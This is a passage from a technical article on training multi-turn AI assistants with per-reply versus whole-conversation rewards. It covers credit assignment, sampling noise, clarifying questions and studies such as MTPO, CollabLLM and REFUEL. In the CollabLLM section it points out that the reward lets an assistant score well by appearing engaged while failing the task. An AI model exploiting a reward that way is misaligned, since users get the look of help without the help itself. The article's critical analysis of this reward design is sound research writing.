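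Suppose a user asks what year the *Titanic* sank. "1912" gives them what they want, a wrong year misleads them, and a question about which *Titanic* they mean wastes their time. A grader who knows the answer will probably put these replies in the same order as their outcomes. The user may then ask about lifeboats, but a short, correct first answer is unlikely to make that exchange worse. Per-message rewards are plausibly enough here.

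Per-reply rewards still depend on the grader knowing the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, the Project Lily reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise check facts. A grader who doesn't know whether the correct year is 1912 or 1913 needs a reference book. Seeing the rest of the conversation is unlikely to help, since the user who asked didn't know the answer either.

Self-contained questions are also rarer than they look. In a dataset used by Zhang and colleagues, annotators judged about 56% of real Google search questions to be ambiguous. For instance, "football" means different sports in different countries, and when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini a question about it, both models chose one meaning without saying so.

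### What a rater would have to foresee

A rater choosing between a direct answer and a clarifying question can't see how the conversation would continue after either one. Shani and colleagues argue that this makes labels on intermediate replies biased as well as noisy, because the quality of a reply can depend heavily on what comes later.

A rater who is only a little too pessimistic can reverse the label. Suppose users give a useful answer to the assistant's question 95% of the time, the assistant then succeeds 95% of the time, and all other conversations fail. Asking then works in about 90% of conversations. A rater who guesses 80% and 85% instead estimates 68%, just below the 70% for answering at once, and so prefers answering at once, which is the worse reply. Neither guess is unreasonable for someone who has never seen the rest of such a conversation.

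Shani and colleagues give a second example, in which an assistant sells a car. A very high opening price looks like a bad message by itself, but it may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. (Better for the seller, that is. The buyer would grade it differently.)

One reply to this argument is that a company could tell raters to prefer a question whenever a request has several plausible readings. A summary of the user's aim, like the one Project Lily's reviewers write, might also remind raters to consider that aim. But whoever writes the rule needs to know when questions help, and the summary is a guess if the request was ambiguous. A developer could find out by continuing a sample of conversations from each competing reply and checking whether the replies raters ranked higher led to better results. If they did, grading single replies is enough for requests of that kind, at least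 until the policy changes much.

### Labels from after the user's answer

Zhang and colleagues remove most of this guesswork by labelling a clarifying question only after a simulated user has responded and the model has answered again. In their main comparison, a model that has learned to ask clarifying questions writes six candidates for each request, and the training methods differ only in how they rank these questions. One method uses a reward model trained on over 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Another ranks the questions by the final answers they lead to. The table gives the F1 scores, which measure overlap with the expected answers.

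| How training ranked the questions | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Final answer after the user's response | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-reply reward model clearly helped only one of the three models, while ranking by the final answer helped all three. However, ranking by the final answer also used an answer key, while the reward model was general-purpose and had no access to the accepted answers. Part of the gap may come from the key rather than from looking further ahead. A third method also looked ahead, ranking questions by how probable the correct answers became after the user's response. With Llama 2, it did slightly worse than the single-reply reward model (27.2 against 28.3).

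The simulated users may also have been too helpful. They had access to the answer to their own question, and although Zhang and colleagues removed responses that contained it word for word, the remaining responses could still hint at it. Clarification even raised scores on questions with only one accepted answer, where there should have been little to clarify.

All the models in the table always ask, so the comparison is about which question to ask, whereas the decision in the running example is whether to ask at all. Zhang and colleagues trained models to make that decision, using labels that compared questions with direct answers. The Llama 2 version asked 56% of the time and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the same share of questions was chosen at random. They didn't train a version on ordinary single-reply labels, so the experiment can't show whether such labels discourage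 asking.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

If training does favour immediate answers, assistants should struggle when users reveal what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 tasks from standard tests, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, and split each instruction into pieces. In one conversation, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user says how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

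GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The assistant could attempt an answer at any time, and the conversation ended when an attempt was correct or the pieces ran out. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the assistant got the full instruction in one message. When the assistant got all the pieces at once, as a list, it kept 95.1% of its full-instruction performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

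The models could often still do the tasks. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (90th percentile) with bad ones (10th percentile). Scores in the good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

Bad runs often began with a premature answer. The assistant filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution, and kept building on it after the user had supplied the real details. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the full instruction at once and 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces. When the user restated everything in a final message, it scored 76.6, still much worse than without the earlier exchange.

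In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the assistant's own replies cause the damage. They repeated the experiment with five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and again found drops, whose size depended on the task and the model. They then replaced every earlier assistant reply in the finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and had the model generate only the last reply again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The net effect is small, since the replacement also deletes useful work. They also tried replacing one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these conversations, replacing at least one of the replies improved the final score.

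This matters for the sufficiency condition because the user's messages stayed the same. A premature answer can lower the chance of success just by remaining in the transcript, and a grader who scores it immediately would have to predict that effect too.

None of these experiments shows that per-message rewards caused the problem, because they test finished models without varying the training. The habit of answering early could equally come from supervised training on complete instructions, or from the text that models learn from before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, partly blame training incentives. They argue that answering early is a rational strategy for a model trained to be helpful and penalised for evasive replies, but they don't test this.

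They also claim that better training alone can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model can recover. That may be true of real users, but in these tasks the user eventually reveals everything. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% and then closed 75–100% of the gap with further training. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied assistants that look up documents and found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-message performance. So the drop isn't inevitable, but the success of further training doesn't show what caused it.

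Someone could look for that cause by training two copies of the same model on the same dialogues, one with grades for individual replies and the other with outcomes, and then giving both models the tasks in pieces. Shani and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with simulated lessons between a teacher and a student.

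## Why is a single score at the end hard to learn from?

An outcome reward is given after a conversation ends, so nobody has to predict how the conversation will go. But the training algorithm then has to turn one score into an update for every reply without knowing which replies led to that score. The simplest algorithms assign the same score to every reply.

### One multiplier for the whole conversation

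Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters. The probability of a complete conversation $\tau$ with $T$ replies is the product of the probabilities of everything the user and the assistant write:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = P(x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(x_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Training changes $\theta$ to raise the expected outcome $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the user's terms drop out of the derivative because they don't contain $\theta$. The result is the policy gradient:

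$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(\tau) - b\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes reply $a_t$ more likely. The factor $R(\tau) - b$, where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it.

A developer can use the formula without knowing how users respond. The multi-turn version in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also weights each turn by the chance that a conversation reaches it, so the model gets little training on replies that come up only in long conversations.

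A single score is hard to learn from because $R(\tau) - b$ is the same for every reply in the conversation. If an assistant misreads a request, apologises and then gets it right, and the conversation succeeds, the update makes both the misreading and the correction more likely. If the conversation fails because of its last reply, the good replies before it become less likely too.

Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, describe a question-answering agent that may search Wikipedia once before it answers. If the agent garbles the search command but knows the answer anyway, the garbled command still gets credit for the correct answer. They gave the search turn its own advantage, based on automatic checks of whether the search ran and whether its results contained the answer. The agent trained this way got 50% of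 answers exactly right, compared with 20–30% for versions with one advantage shared across both turns. The task has only two turns, and the checks require a known answer.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for single solutions to maths problems, where every token in a solution gets the same advantage. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a multi-turn objective that averages over the tokens in each response and then over the responses, so a short reply counts as much as a long one. This changes how much each token counts, but a mistake and its repair still get the same advantage.

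### Right on average, wrong in many conversations

The shared multiplier does not bias the policy gradient. Suppose an assistant misreads a third of requests, and users succeed 60% of the time after a misreading and 90% of the time otherwise. The baseline is the overall success rate, $b = 0.8$. In 60% of the conversations with a misreading, the multiplier is +0.2 and the update reinforces the misreading. In the other 40%, the multiplier is −0.8 and the update discourages it. The average multiplier after a misreading is $0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.8 = -0.2$, so over many conversations training discourages misreading.

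Suppose that after a misreading the assistant repairs its mistake three times out of four, and that users succeed 75% of the time when it does and 15% of the time when it doesn't.

| Reply | Chance of success | Average multiplier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request correctly | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Misread it | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Repair the mistake | 0.75 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
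| Carry on without a repair | 0.15 | −0.65 | −0.45 |

The repair has a negative average multiplier even though it is the best thing the assistant can do at that point. After a misreading, the average multipliers for both options are 0.2 below their true advantages, because the earlier mistake has already lowered the chance of success. This offset cancels out in the average update. The probabilities of the possible replies must add up to 1, so applying the same negative multiplier to every reply, in proportion to how often it occurs, changes nothing on average. The average update therefore still makes the repair more likely relative to the alternative.

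*RTPO* (2026) describes the multiplier as a mixture of the reply's own advantage, the effect of the state the reply started from, and chance in what happens later. The last two don't cancel out within a single conversation, and when they dominate, an update can make a good reply less likely or a bad one more likely. A critic can remove the effect of the starting state by predicting the chance of success separately at each point. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) likewise distinguishes a turn-level advantage, which needs such a prediction, from a trajectory-level one, which does not.

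### How much of the score belongs to one reply

A simple model shows how the noise grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose that the outcome is a sum of contributions, $R = C_1 + \dots + C_T$, which are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = T\sigma^2, \qquad \frac{\operatorname{Var}(C_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)} = \frac{1}{T}.$$

In a conversation with $T$ replies, each reply accounts for $1/T$ of the variation in the final score. With eight replies, that is 12.5%, and the other seven replies account for the remaining 87.5%. A developer comparing two versions of one reply therefore needs eight times as many conversations to get the precision that a score for that reply alone would give, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of conversations.

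Zhang's (2026) survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reaches a similar estimate from the policy gradient. The same noisy multiplier enters the update once for every turn, so the total variance grows in proportion to $T$. Zhang concludes that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. The simple model also gives a factor of 100 if one compares variances, but a factor of 10 if one compares standard deviations.

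Real conversations break the model's assumptions in several ways:

- Contributions often depend on each other. A clarifying question helps only if the assistant uses the answer, and a repair is useful only after a mistake, so the contributions are neither independent nor simply additive.
- Some replies matter much more than others. If one of eight replies accounts for half the variance, the other seven have about 7% each.
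- The user's mood, knowledge and patience also affect the outcome, which lowers every reply's share.

The simple model also treats early and late replies alike. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies processes in which each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. If at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference survives each step, the number of outcomes needed to detect an error $k$ steps before the end grows as $(1/\eta)^k$. An error seven steps before the end then takes about 12 times as many outcomes to detect as one at the end if $\eta = 0.7$, and about twice as many if $\eta = 0.9$. Emadi tested the theory on synthetic processes and school maths problems, and did not measure $\eta$ for conversations.

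This exponential growth is also less of a problem if only the final outcome matters. The early error is hard to detect because it barely changes the chance of success, so leaving it uncorrected does little harm. Long conversations are a greater concern when an early reply does decide the outcome and many later replies add noise.

### Thirty conversations for one comparison

In the running example of a user who wants a shorter report, answering at once succeeds 70% of the time and asking a question first succeeds 90% of the time. With $n$ conversations for each opening, the standard error of the measured difference is

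$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.1}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3}{n}}.$$

The true difference of 0.2 equals two standard errors when $n$ is 30, which means 30 conversations with each opening and 60 in total. Even then, about half of such experiments would measure a difference smaller than two standard errors. This is a large effect, and smaller ones take many more conversations. Telling 88% from 90% by the same standard takes nearly 2,000 with each opening.

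Training can update the policy before it's clear which option is better, because each update is small and wrong ones partly cancel out over time. The policy can also learn from many different ambiguous requests at once, so it doesn't need 30 attempts at each. The calculation still gives a rough idea of how much experience the policy needs before the signal stands out from the noise.

GRPO learns from smaller groups. If four of eight rollouts open with a question and four answer at once, asking succeeds more often in about 60% of groups. The two openings tie in 29%, and answering at once does better in 11%, which pushes the policy toward the worse opening.

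Some groups produce no update. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time, all eight rollouts succeed with probability $0.8^8$, or about 17%. Every reward then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. Asking is not reinforced, even if half the rollouts asked. The problem grows as the policy improves. Once it asks 90% of the time and succeeds 88% of the time, all eight rollouts succeed in about 36% of groups, and at 95% success they do in about 66%. Groups of sixteen would cut the 17% to about 3%, but each group would take twice as much compute.

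An option that takes less compute is to choose prompts that the policy gets right about half the time. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with small models on maths problems in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* For the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on one model and 0.8 on another. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of these results, so the gain was modest. In a general assistant, such a filter would also change which users' requests the policy learns from.

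### When a transcript can't reveal the cause

More conversations reduce noise, but they may not show whether a reply caused the outcome. Zhang's survey includes two results on when they can show this.

The favourable result concerns an experiment that returns to the same point in a conversation. One copy continues with reply $a$ and the other with an alternative $a'$. Everything relevant has to be the same at the start, including the user's hidden knowledge and goals and the state of any database. The same policy, kind of user and scoring rule then have to govern both continuations. Under these conditions, the average difference in outcome over repeated pairs is an unbiased estimate of

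$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid \text{same state before the reply}\big].$$

This is the causal effect of sending $a$ instead of $a'$, but only for that alternative and that way of continuing the conversation. In the running example, asking instead of answering at once has an effect of +0.2, but the effect is −0.1 for the worse assistant that tends to ignore users' answers.

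A developer can approximate this experiment with a user simulator by saving its instructions and the conversation so far. Zhang warns that feeding the same text back into a model may not restore its exact internal state, and recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they differ. The experiment is impossible with a real person, who can't forget the first reply before reading the second.

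The unfavourable result concerns logs. Zhang's example has a hidden variable $Z$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a text history that never varies, an action $A$ that always equals $Z$, and a reward that is always 1. To put this in terms of a conversation, suppose that half the callers to a help desk are patient ($Z = 1$) and half are in a hurry ($Z = 0$). The staff can hear which is which, so they ask patient callers a question and give hurried callers an immediate answer. Every call succeeds, but the written log doesn't record the tone of voice. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

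| | Patient caller, question | Patient caller, immediate answer | Hurried caller, question | Hurried caller, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the log? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| World 1 | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| World 2 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

In World 1, asking everyone would always succeed and answering everyone immediately would succeed half the time, so asking has an average effect of $+1/2$. In World 2, the effect is $-1/2$. No amount of log data can distinguish the two worlds, because the log never includes the cases in which they differ. A method that assigns credit from the text would still produce an estimate, but it could have the wrong sign.

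This problem applies mainly to logs from people or systems that knew more than the transcript shows. A language model that chooses its reply from the transcript alone can't adapt it to the caller's tone of voice. Across the model's rollouts from the same transcript, both replies go to a similar mix of patient and hurried users, so comparing outcomes is fair as long as the model sometimes tries each reply. The problem also arises if the assistant had the user's account details or memories from earlier conversations and the developer left them out of the training data. Of the 42 methods that Zhang's survey examined in full, only 10 explicitly address information that the learner doesn't observe.

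### The case that outcomes are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that learning from outcomes need not be much harder than learning from a reward at every step. They start from a fixed set of trajectories, each with a total reward $R$, and fit a model $\hat r$ of the reward at each step so that its values add up to the total:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

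Here $H$ is the number of steps. A developer can then use $\hat r$ with any algorithm that expects a reward at each step. For a policy $\pi$, the error in the estimated total is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward models, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. If $C$ stays fixed, doubling the length of the task requires at most about eight times as much data for the same precision. That is expensive, but it isn't exponential.

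The coverage assumption is that $C$ is reasonably small. It compares how often $\pi$ and the policy that collected the data, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, reach each state and take each action:

$$C = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h, a_h)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s_h, a_h)}$$

Here $d$ is the probability of reaching that state and taking that action. The proof relies on trajectories with different beginnings passing through the same state. If the fitted model gives too much reward to one beginning and too little to one ending, the errors cancel when that beginning and ending occur together. They can't cancel in every combination, so the errors show up in the data.

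Whether conversations meet this assumption depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the logged assistant chose at random between two replies at each of eight turns, and the new policy always chooses the first. If the state is just the turn number, $C = 2$. If the state is the full transcript, only one logged conversation in $2^8$ matches the new policy's choices, so $C = 256$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for language models, covering every state is as demanding as covering every trajectory when the last state contains the whole history. Emadi says their result doesn't apply to his setting because coverage worsens exponentially with length.

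Two methods could partly solve this problem. The developer could replace the transcript with a short summary, as in NJFun's 62 states, if the summary keeps everything that matters for the rest of the conversation. The developer could also collect new conversations after each small change to the policy. If the new policy raises the probability of each preferred reply only from 0.5 to 0.6, $C$ over eight replies is $1.2^8$, or about 4.3. Over 30 replies, it would still reach about 237.

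The result is also narrower than it first appears because of how Jia and colleagues define a reward at each step. If the only true reward is success at the end, their step-by-step data is a series of zeros followed by the final score, which contains no more information than the final score alone. The result therefore doesn't show that a judge who could estimate each reply's advantage would be useless.

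They do prove a separate result about such estimates. If a developer rewards each reply with its advantage under some fixed policy and adds up these rewards, the best policy stays the same. Adding up Q-values can change it, because each Q-value counts the same eventual success again. (The method of Jiang and colleagues avoids this by training each reply only on its own Q-value.)

In a follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chen, Jia and colleagues find a further limit to the equivalence. When a learner collects its own data, they again find that outcomes are nearly as good as step rewards if coverage is good. But they also construct two-step problems in which the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of reward parameters, $d$, if the learner sees both rewards, and exponentially with $d$ if it sees only their sum. These are worst cases, and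 nothing suggests that ordinary conversations resemble them, but they show that outcomes can be hard to learn from even when a conversation is short.

### The cost of finer credit

Even if one shared score wastes information, recovering that information can take more effort than it is worth. Singh and colleagues tested this by cutting each maths solution at five points and generating four continuations from each cut. They used the share of continuations that reached the right answer to estimate the chance of success at that point, then credited each segment with the change in that chance.

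After equal numbers of updates, this finer method was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than outcome-only GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates, while the finer method made only 50 and ended 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it was still 7.8 points behind.

These models were small and wrote single solutions, mostly a few hundred tokens long. Finer credit might help more in a conversation where one early reply decides the outcome. Estimating it this way would also take more compute, because every continuation needs a simulated user as well as the assistant.

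## Do assistants trained on whole conversations do better?

In the maths experiments of Singh and colleagues, the drawbacks of finer credit outweighed its benefits, but those involved no user. Three research projects from 2024 and 2025 tested whether conversational assistants do better when each reply also gets credit for what follows. All three report that this helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely, and some of it had other causes.

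### Preferences between whole lessons

Shani and colleagues train on comparisons between two finished conversations about the same subject. Ordinary RLHF would use such comparisons to learn a score for each conversation, but no set of scores can match the choices of a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Their method, MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization), instead uses a model that predicts the probability $\mathcal{P}(\tau \succ \tau')$ that the judge prefers conversation $\tau$ to $\tau'$.

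Without scores, a policy can only be better or worse than another policy. MTPO therefore looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. To find it, MTPO needs to know how much each reply contributes to winning. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, its Q-value is

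$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathcal{P}(\tau \succ \pi') \mid s, a\big].$$

The Q-value is the chance that a conversation which continues from $s$ with reply $a$ will beat one that the opponent $\pi'$ starts from the beginning, not from $s$. If a teacher opens with a dull lecture and then recovers, the recovery gets a high Q-value only if the whole lesson compares well with lessons that started better.

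In self-play, the opponent is the current policy itself. Each update has the form

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\,\eta Q(s,a)},$$

where $\mu$ is the starting model, $\eta$ the step size and $\alpha$ the strength of the pull back toward $\mu$. The opponent improves along with the policy, so a reply that beat last week's version may no longer earn a high Q-value. Shani and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium, with a bound on the remaining distance that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$. The proof assumes exact Q-values. In practice, a critic estimates one value per reply.

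They also tested two related methods. MTPO-τ plays a blend of the current policy and the starting model against itself, which may keep the two conversations in a pair from becoming too similar to learn from. Multi-turn RLHF uses the same kind of training, but a fixed reward model scores the finished conversations.

The main test, Education Dialogue, is a simulated lesson in which the policy plays a teacher explaining a subject such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. The student prefers a certain way of learning, such as hands-on activities, which the teacher doesn't know at the start. If the teacher ignores this preference, the student may become rude or anxious. Small T5 language models learned to play both roles from example lessons written by Google's Gemini Ultra.

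Gemini also supplied the preferences. It was instructed to look for clear and enthusiastic teaching, questions and active participation, described in the instructions as elements "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". The outcome is therefore the quality of the lesson as a conversation, and Gemini could prefer a lesson that didn't teach much.

### Labels with and without the rest of the lesson

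For comparison, Shani and colleagues trained policies on labels for single replies. They generated two teacher replies at the same point in a lesson and labelled them in one of two ways. In the prediction version, Gemini predicts which reply will lead to a better lesson. In the continuation version, the simulation finishes both lessons before Gemini chooses, so the choice doesn't require foresight, which raters lack.

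Gemini Ultra then judged 1,000 conversations for each pair of methods. The single-turn RLHF in this table uses the prediction version.

| Comparison | Wins with 770M-parameter models | Wins with 3B-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
| Single-turn RLHF against the starting model | 79.4% | 70.5% |
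| Multi-turn RLHF against the starting model | 83.6% | 89.9% |

MTPO-τ's 72.3% and 95.1% are the most striking results, but they reflect both training on whole conversations and replacing a fixed reward model with self-play. Multi-turn RLHF also trains on whole conversations but keeps a reward model, so its 54.8% and 82.0% are better measures of what whole conversations contribute. At the smaller size, self-play made much more difference than training on whole conversations.

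The 82% is a large effect, but single-turn RLHF did worse against its own starting model at 3B than at 770M, so the gap may have grown partly because the baseline worked badly at the larger size. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

Shani and colleagues tested the continuation version only with a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL. MTPO-τ beat it in 63.4% of comparisons and the prediction version in 64.6%. In direct comparisons between the two single-turn versions, the prediction version won 51.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across training runs. Showing the judge how the lesson ended therefore produced no detectable improvement, which is surprising if poor foresight is the main problem with single-reply labels.

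Shani and colleagues suggest two reasons why an estimate of a reply's long-term value might not be enough. The estimate becomes biased as the policy changes, which is why Jiang and colleagues refit their Q-model. The labels also compare only replies with the same history, so they never show that a lesson should have started differently. Noise is another possible reason, because a single continuation is weak evidence of how a reply turns out on average. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

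Shani and colleagues also used Car Dealer, an existing simulation in which the policy tries to sell a car for as much as possible. The outcome is the sale price, which a model extracts from the finished conversation. Reinforcement learning directly on the price reached an average of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 although it learned only from comparisons between sales. When MTPO and multi-turn RLHF both learned from stored comparisons, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF 53.2. The margins of error are about 0.3. Comparisons between whole conversations can therefore be nearly as useful for training as the price itself. The experiment had no single-turn baseline, so it doesn't show whether looking further ahead helps.

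### Scoring a reply after the conversation continues

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score each reply by simulating what happens next. For a reply $a$ in conversation $s$ with a user whose goal is $g$, their multiturn-aware reward is

$$\text{MR}(a \mid s, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(s, a, f \mid g)\big],$$

where $f$ is a possible continuation. Apart from a limit on how far the simulation runs, this is a Q-value. The simulated user knows the goal, but the assistant has to find it out. The conversation reward has three terms:

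$$R^* = \underbrace{S(\text{solution},\, y_g)}_{\text{task}} \;-\; \underbrace{\min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{R_{\text{LLM}}}_{\text{interactivity}}$$

The task term compares the solution in the conversation with a reference $y_g$. Depending on the task, it measures a document's similarity to an original article, whether code passes its tests, or whether a maths answer is correct. The length term penalises text the user has to read and write. For code and maths, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.5 points, and the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

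A correct maths answer after 1,000 tokens, with an interactivity rating of 0.6, earns a reward of $1 - 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$. A wrong answer of the same length with a perfect interactivity rating earns 0.5. The assistant can therefore gain reward by seeming engaged even when it fails the task, though a correct answer earns more.

Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so a look-ahead window $w$ limits the number of further turns. Wu and colleagues used $w = 2$ and averaged three simulated continuations for each reply. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, and the assistant was Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained with several algorithms, including PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes pairs of replies and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other.

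The window allows the cleanest test of looking ahead in any of the three projects, because setting $w = 0$ removes the simulated future but keeps the model, the goal and the reward terms the same. The three-part formula then scores the conversation immediately after the reply. On document editing, training with windows of one, two or three turns produced better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than training with $w = 0$. Training with these windows also beat training on an immediate helpfulness rating or on the immediate task score alone. Wider windows generally helped but required more computation, so Wu and colleagues chose two turns as a compromise.

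A coding example shows how the rewards differ. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other asks about the user's preferences.

- The helpfulness judge preferred the immediate code because it looked more complete.
- The task score gave both replies zero, since one had the wrong code and the other had none.
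- The full formula with $w = 0$ slightly preferred the question, because it was shorter and more engaging.
- With a window of two or three turns, the question scored much higher, because the simulation reached the correct code that followed.

The ablation covers one task and uses the same kind of simulated user in training and testing. It is still good evidence that simulating future turns, and not just the choice of reward terms, improved the result in that setting.

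### Small absolute gains and extra questions

The best-known result from CollabLLM is an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance. This is a relative gain over the same base model with instructions to ask follow-up and clarifying questions. The absolute scores are less dramatic:

| Task | Base model | Base model with instructions | CollabLLM (DPO with fresh conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
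| Document editing, similarity to the original (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, share of tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths, correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The relative gains are 5%, 18% and 32%, which average 18.5%. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. On 200 maths problems, the 4.0-point gain means 33 correct answers instead of 25.

Neither baseline in the table was trained on the same tasks with an immediate reward, so the table shows that CollabLLM training beats careful prompting, but not how much of the gain comes from looking ahead. Wu and colleagues also report a 46.3% average gain in interactivity, which is less surprising because the model is rewarded directly for interactivity.

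They then tested whether the version trained on coding had learned when to ask for clarification. In Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, some questions are ambiguous. For instance, after a story about a trip to the zoo with grandparents, "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child. The assistant should ask for clarification if the question is ambiguous and answer directly otherwise.

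| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification much more often when it was needed, but it also interrupted more people who had asked a clear question. If both mistakes are equally bad, the change pays off only if more than a third of questions are ambiguous:

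$$p \times 36.6 > (1-p) \times 18.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.33$$

In a product where most requests are clear, the trained model would choose the wrong action more often than the base model. The extra questions may come from the interactivity term as much as from looking ahead. The test doesn't include a version trained without that term, and it measures only whether the model answered or asked, so a direct but wrong answer counts as the right action.

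Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with the base model, the base model with instructions, or CollabLLM, without knowing which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. People using CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those using the base model and 15.6% less than those using the base model with instructions. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of participants rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% for the base model.

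Ratings of the base model fell later in the conversation, while those of CollabLLM rose. One participant complained that the base model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". There was also a complaint about CollabLLM, which a participant said asked for information they had already given.

This is valuable evidence because real people used the assistants, but the instructions favoured an assistant that asks questions. Participants first wrote notes about their ideas and were then instructed to share them gradually over at least eight exchanges. An assistant that asks questions is less useful to someone who puts every requirement in the first message. The study also had no assistant trained with $w = 0$, so it can't show that people would notice the benefit of looking ahead.

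### Two futures from the same point

REFUEL, the training method in *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), learns from pairs of simulated continuations of the same conversation. It starts a conversation between the current policy and a simulated user and picks one of the assistant's turns at random. The policy generates two replies for that turn, and the simulation finishes the conversation after each one. A reward model scores both complete conversations. The difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two replies' Q-values, much like the paired experiment in Zhang's survey.

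REFUEL turns this difference into a policy update without a critic. It adapts the earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, with the old policy as the starting point, the Q-value in place of the grade and $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$:

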